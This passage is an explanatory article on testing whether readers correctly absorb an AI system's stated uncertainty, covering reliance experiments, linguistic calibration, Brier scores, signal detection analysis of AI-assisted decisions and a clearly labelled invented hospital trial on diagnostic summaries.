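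In one experiment, 50 people played with two agents. Both agents used the same 20 moderately confident phrases, but one also used 10 highly confident phrases and the other used 10 unconfident ones. People relied on the moderate phrases 52.4% of the time with the confident agent and 57.4% with the unconfident one. A moderate phrase such as "I'm pretty sure" seems to sound weaker from an agent that often sounds certain. The difference of about 5 points is less certain than the paper's test implies, because the test seems to count 1,000 resamples of the data as new observations. If all the responses were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

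Other experiments found that context also affected reliance. People relied on moderate phrases 58% to 60% of the time for mathematics and algebra, and 50% to 53% for law, philosophy and religion. Adding a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by an average of 1.7 points. A company could therefore increase reliance on its chatbot's answers by making it friendlier, even if it kept every hedge.

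Like the recruiter's choice between two applicants, the choice people make in the game reveals little about how certain they are. If a right answer gains as many points as a wrong one loses, relying on an answer makes sense whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. A tester can move that threshold by changing the points. To match the 10% threshold above which the scan is worthwhile, the tester would have to make a right answer gain nine times as many points as a wrong one loses.

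The method also doesn't test whether readers rely on the right answers, because they can't compare the answer with their own knowledge, as a doctor would. The method works best for comparing phrases or checking whether a phrase that worked in one product has the same effect in another.

### Scoring what readers forecast

Steyvers and colleagues asked readers how likely an answer was to be right, and found a large gap between the models' confidence and the readers'. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) define a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. They measured this with the expected calibration error of the probabilities that readers gave their top answers. The definition depends on the kind of reader, so a text could be calibrated for radiologists but not for patients.

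Band and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, to write such texts. They first sampled eight paragraphs on the same question and had another model combine them, expressing confidence in each claim according to how often it appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs gave *Treasure Island* as the answer, the combined version might give that answer a 75% chance. After learning from these examples, the model wrote new paragraphs and received a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the right answer. This reward is highest on average when the reader's probabilities are accurate.

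They then tested the model with human readers on about 1,000 trivia questions. Readers of its paragraphs had a calibration error of 0.116, compared with 0.404 for readers of a version trained only to be factual. Accuracy was almost the same, at 60.1% and 59.6%.

The comparison depends on the readers' instructions, which were to interpret each paragraph literally and ignore their own knowledge. They also saw the right answer while rating. The factual version rarely expressed doubt, so a literal reader would assign its answers 100% confidence. Since those answers were right 59.6% of the time, the error would be 1 − 0.596 = 0.404, which is the figure reported. Ordinary readers would probably have doubted some of the answers, which would make the gap smaller. The researchers also stopped using five of their 15 raters because those five often disagreed with a model's ratings. The study shows that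 the confidence stated in the new paragraphs was accurate, but not that ordinary readers would come to share it.

A useless text can score well on calibration, just as the system that attaches 65% confidence to every answer would. Band and colleagues therefore also confirmed that readers' forecasts covered a wide range.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. If readers give every answer a 60% chance of being right, and 60% of the answers are right, their calibration error is zero and their Brier score is 0.24. If another text leads them to say 90% for half the answers and 30% for the rest, and both figures are accurate, their calibration error is still zero but their Brier score improves to 0.15.

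For the breathless patient, a test should score the forecast for embolism. The version of calibration that Band and colleagues measured covers only the reader's top answer, which would usually be pneumonia. A doctor could be perfectly calibrated about pneumonia and still divide the remaining probability wrongly between embolism and heart failure. A stricter version in the same paper requires calibration for every possible answer, which is closer to what a doctor needs when deciding whether to order a scan.

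### Telling better judgment from less caution

If a new display leads doctors to order more scans, they may have become better at recognising who needs one, or they may just be ordering scans more freely. Signal detection theory separates these explanations. It uses the hit rate *H*, the share of patients with an embolism whom the doctor scans, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share without one whom the doctor scans anyway:

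$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(80%) = 0.84. The sensitivity *d'* measures how well the doctor tells the two groups apart. The criterion *c* measures how much evidence the doctor requires before ordering a scan, and a negative value means the doctor requires relatively little.

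A doctor with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a sensitivity of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 and a criterion of 0. A colleague with rates of 90% and 34% has a sensitivity of 1.28 + 0.41 = 1.69 and a criterion of −0.43. They are equally good at telling patients apart, but the colleague orders scans more readily.

Which doctor does better depends on how much a missed embolism counts relative to a scan. If each scan counts as a loss of 1 and each missed embolism as a loss of 10, the colleague does better. Among 100 patients, 20 with an embolism, the first doctor orders 32 scans and misses 4 embolisms, for a total loss of 72. The colleague orders about 45 scans and misses 2, for a loss of about 65. If a missed embolism counted as a loss of only 2, the totals would be 40 and about 49, and the first doctor would do better.

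In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used this approach to test several kinds of AI help. They asked 290 people in the UK whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. Participants did 10 practice trials with feedback and then 10 without. One group had no AI. Three groups saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations came alone for one group, with an explanation and signs of uncertainty for another, and with tools for exploring other interpretations for the third. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

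| | Change in criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation and uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with exploration | −0.21 |
| Exploration without recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation became more inclined to say the theme was present. The group that also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty shifted most. Adding uncertainty to a recommendation therefore did not make people as cautious as they were with no recommendation, though the study can't separate the effects of the uncertainty and the explanation.

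Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but it was not necessarily a mistake. People without AI were already reluctant to say that a theme was present. If missing a theme has serious consequences, as missing an embolism does, a lower threshold could be an improvement. The shift may also have a simpler cause, since a cautious person who partly follows an AI that says "present" more often than they do will also say it more often. The formula would then give a lower criterion, even if the person treated the recommendation as one more piece of evidence and required as much evidence as before.

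Signal detection studies differ in what they count as a hit. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a hit means accepting correct advice after first disagreeing with it, and a false alarm means accepting wrong advice. Sensitivity in that study measures how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice, so its values are not comparable with Benk and Miller's.

When each reader sees few cases, rates of 0% or 100% are common, and *z* is infinite for both. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) avoids infinite values by adding 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases. A doctor who scans all 10 patients with an embolism would then have a hit rate of 10.5/11, or 95%.

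### An invented trial on the breathless patient

A hospital wants to know whether doctors learn enough from its one-line summaries. It randomly assigns each doctor to one of three displays: the full probabilities, the summary "consistent with pneumonia", or the same summary with the warning "Other diagnoses are possible." All the doctors also see the patient's record.

Each doctor judges ten patients. For five of them, the diagnosis is uncertain, and the source gives embolism a 41% chance. For the other five, pneumonia is nearly certain according to the source, which gives embolism a 1% chance. The near-certain cases are included to detect a display that makes doctors doubt every diagnosis.

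Doctors should choose tests from a list before giving probabilities for several diagnoses, and they should not be able to go back and change their choices. The summary never mentions embolism, so asking "How likely is embolism?" first would remind them of it. The hospital should also keep each doctor on one type of display, because someone who had just seen full probabilities might read the next summary more suspiciously.

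All the results in this table are invented. The losses assume that the source's probabilities are right.

| | Full probabilities | Summary | Summary with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief in embolism, source 41% | 38% | 9% | 25% |
| Average belief in embolism, source 1% | 3% | 7% | 22% |
| Doctors ordering a scan, source 41% | 94% | 30% | 85% |
| Doctors ordering a scan, source 1% | 8% | 22% | 80% |
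| Expected loss per patient, source 41% | 1.19 | 3.17 | 1.47 |
| Expected loss per patient, source 1% | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Sensitivity | 2.96 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Criterion | −0.07 | 0.65 | −0.94 |

A hit here means scanning a patient the source puts at 41%, and a false alarm means scanning one it puts at 1%.

The near-certain cases show that doctors who saw the warning ordered scans for almost everyone. Their criterion for ordering a scan fell sharply, but they were no better at telling the two groups of patients apart. If the hospital had tested only the divided cases, the warning would have looked like an easy fix, because it cut the loss from 3.17 to 1.47.

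The hospital should also weight the cases by how often they occur. If only one patient in ten is a divided case, the average loss is 0.27 with full probabilities, 0.59 with the plain summary and 0.88 with the warning. With these results, the warning would improve on the plain summary only if more than about 23% of patients were divided cases.

The results can also show whether doctors ordered the wrong number of scans or scanned the wrong patients. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction for people who follow AI advice, by comparing them with an ideal decision-maker who relies on the AI equally often. In this trial, doctors who saw the summary scanned 26% of patients, with an average loss of 1.73. Ordering the same number of scans, but only for divided cases, would have reduced the loss to 1.29. Scanning every divided case and nobody else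 would have reduced it to 0.55. Of the 1.18 in avoidable loss, 0.74 therefore came from ordering too few scans and 0.44 from scanning the wrong patients.

Finally, the hospital can compare what each doctor believes with what they decide. Some who saw the full probabilities might put embolism at 38% and still not order a scan. A clearer display wouldn't change that, because they might want a D-dimer test first or think the scan's risks are greater than the hospital assumed.

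### How many readers and cases

The invented differences are large enough to find with a few dozen doctors, but real ones may be much smaller. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two scan rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is roughly

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

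Detecting a rise from 70% to 80% would take about 290 decisions per group. Decisions by the same doctor are not independent, because some doctors order more scans than others. If their correlation is 0.2, five divided cases per doctor provide as much information as about 2.8 independent decisions, so the trial would need about 105 doctors in each group.

Adding more doctors to a study cannot make up for having too few cases, a problem that also limited the logic-puzzle study. Drawing each doctor's cases at random from a large pool works better, because different doctors then see different patients.

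Showing that two displays work equally well takes a bigger trial than showing that one is better. If about 80% of decisions are right with each display, each group needs nearly 1,400 independent decisions to narrow the 95% confidence interval for the difference to ±3 percentage points. Benk and Miller had about 58 people per group, so their finding of no significant difference in accuracy does not rule out a modest one.

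### Time limits, expert readers and unknown answers

A trial without time pressure shows whether doctors can use a display, but not whether they will on a busy shift. In Benk and Miller's study, people took an average of 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds when they explored the evidence without a recommendation. Full probabilities might also take longer to read than a summary, and lose some of their advantage when other patients are waiting. The hospital could measure how long its doctors usually spend on such a screen and base the trial's time limit on that. A queue of other tasks would be more realistic than a countdown, because doctors could choose which patients to give more time to.

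The test readers should be people who would use the display. Benk and Miller found that participants with more knowledge of the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in criterion, and concluded that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. But their participants were all laypeople, so the result may not hold for emergency doctors. Many doctors would consider embolism in any breathless patient, even if the summary left it out, so a trial on students could exaggerate the harm from the omission.

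Experts may also have good reasons to disagree with the source. If the source's estimate for embolism is 41%, a doctor who notices a recent long flight in the record may reasonably put it at 55% without having misread the estimate. Random assignment helps because doctors in every group see the same records, so a difference between the groups' average beliefs must come from the displays or from chance.

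The invented trial calculated losses from the source's probabilities, so nobody had to find out which patients had an embolism. This works only if those probabilities are calibrated, so the hospital would first have to check them against later diagnoses. Many decisions, such as which applicant to hire or which research project to fund, may have no agreed right answer to check against.

A tester can still measure whether the uncertainty reached the reader. The tester could ask recruiters how likely they think it is that the hiring program's first choice is really better than its second, then compare their answers with the 61% that the scores support. Random assignment can also show whether a display changes decisions, as it did when a university randomly showed admissions officers one of two models' scores. It cannot show which decisions were better unless the tester chooses a later outcome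 in advance to judge them by, such as whether the new employee is still in the job after a year.
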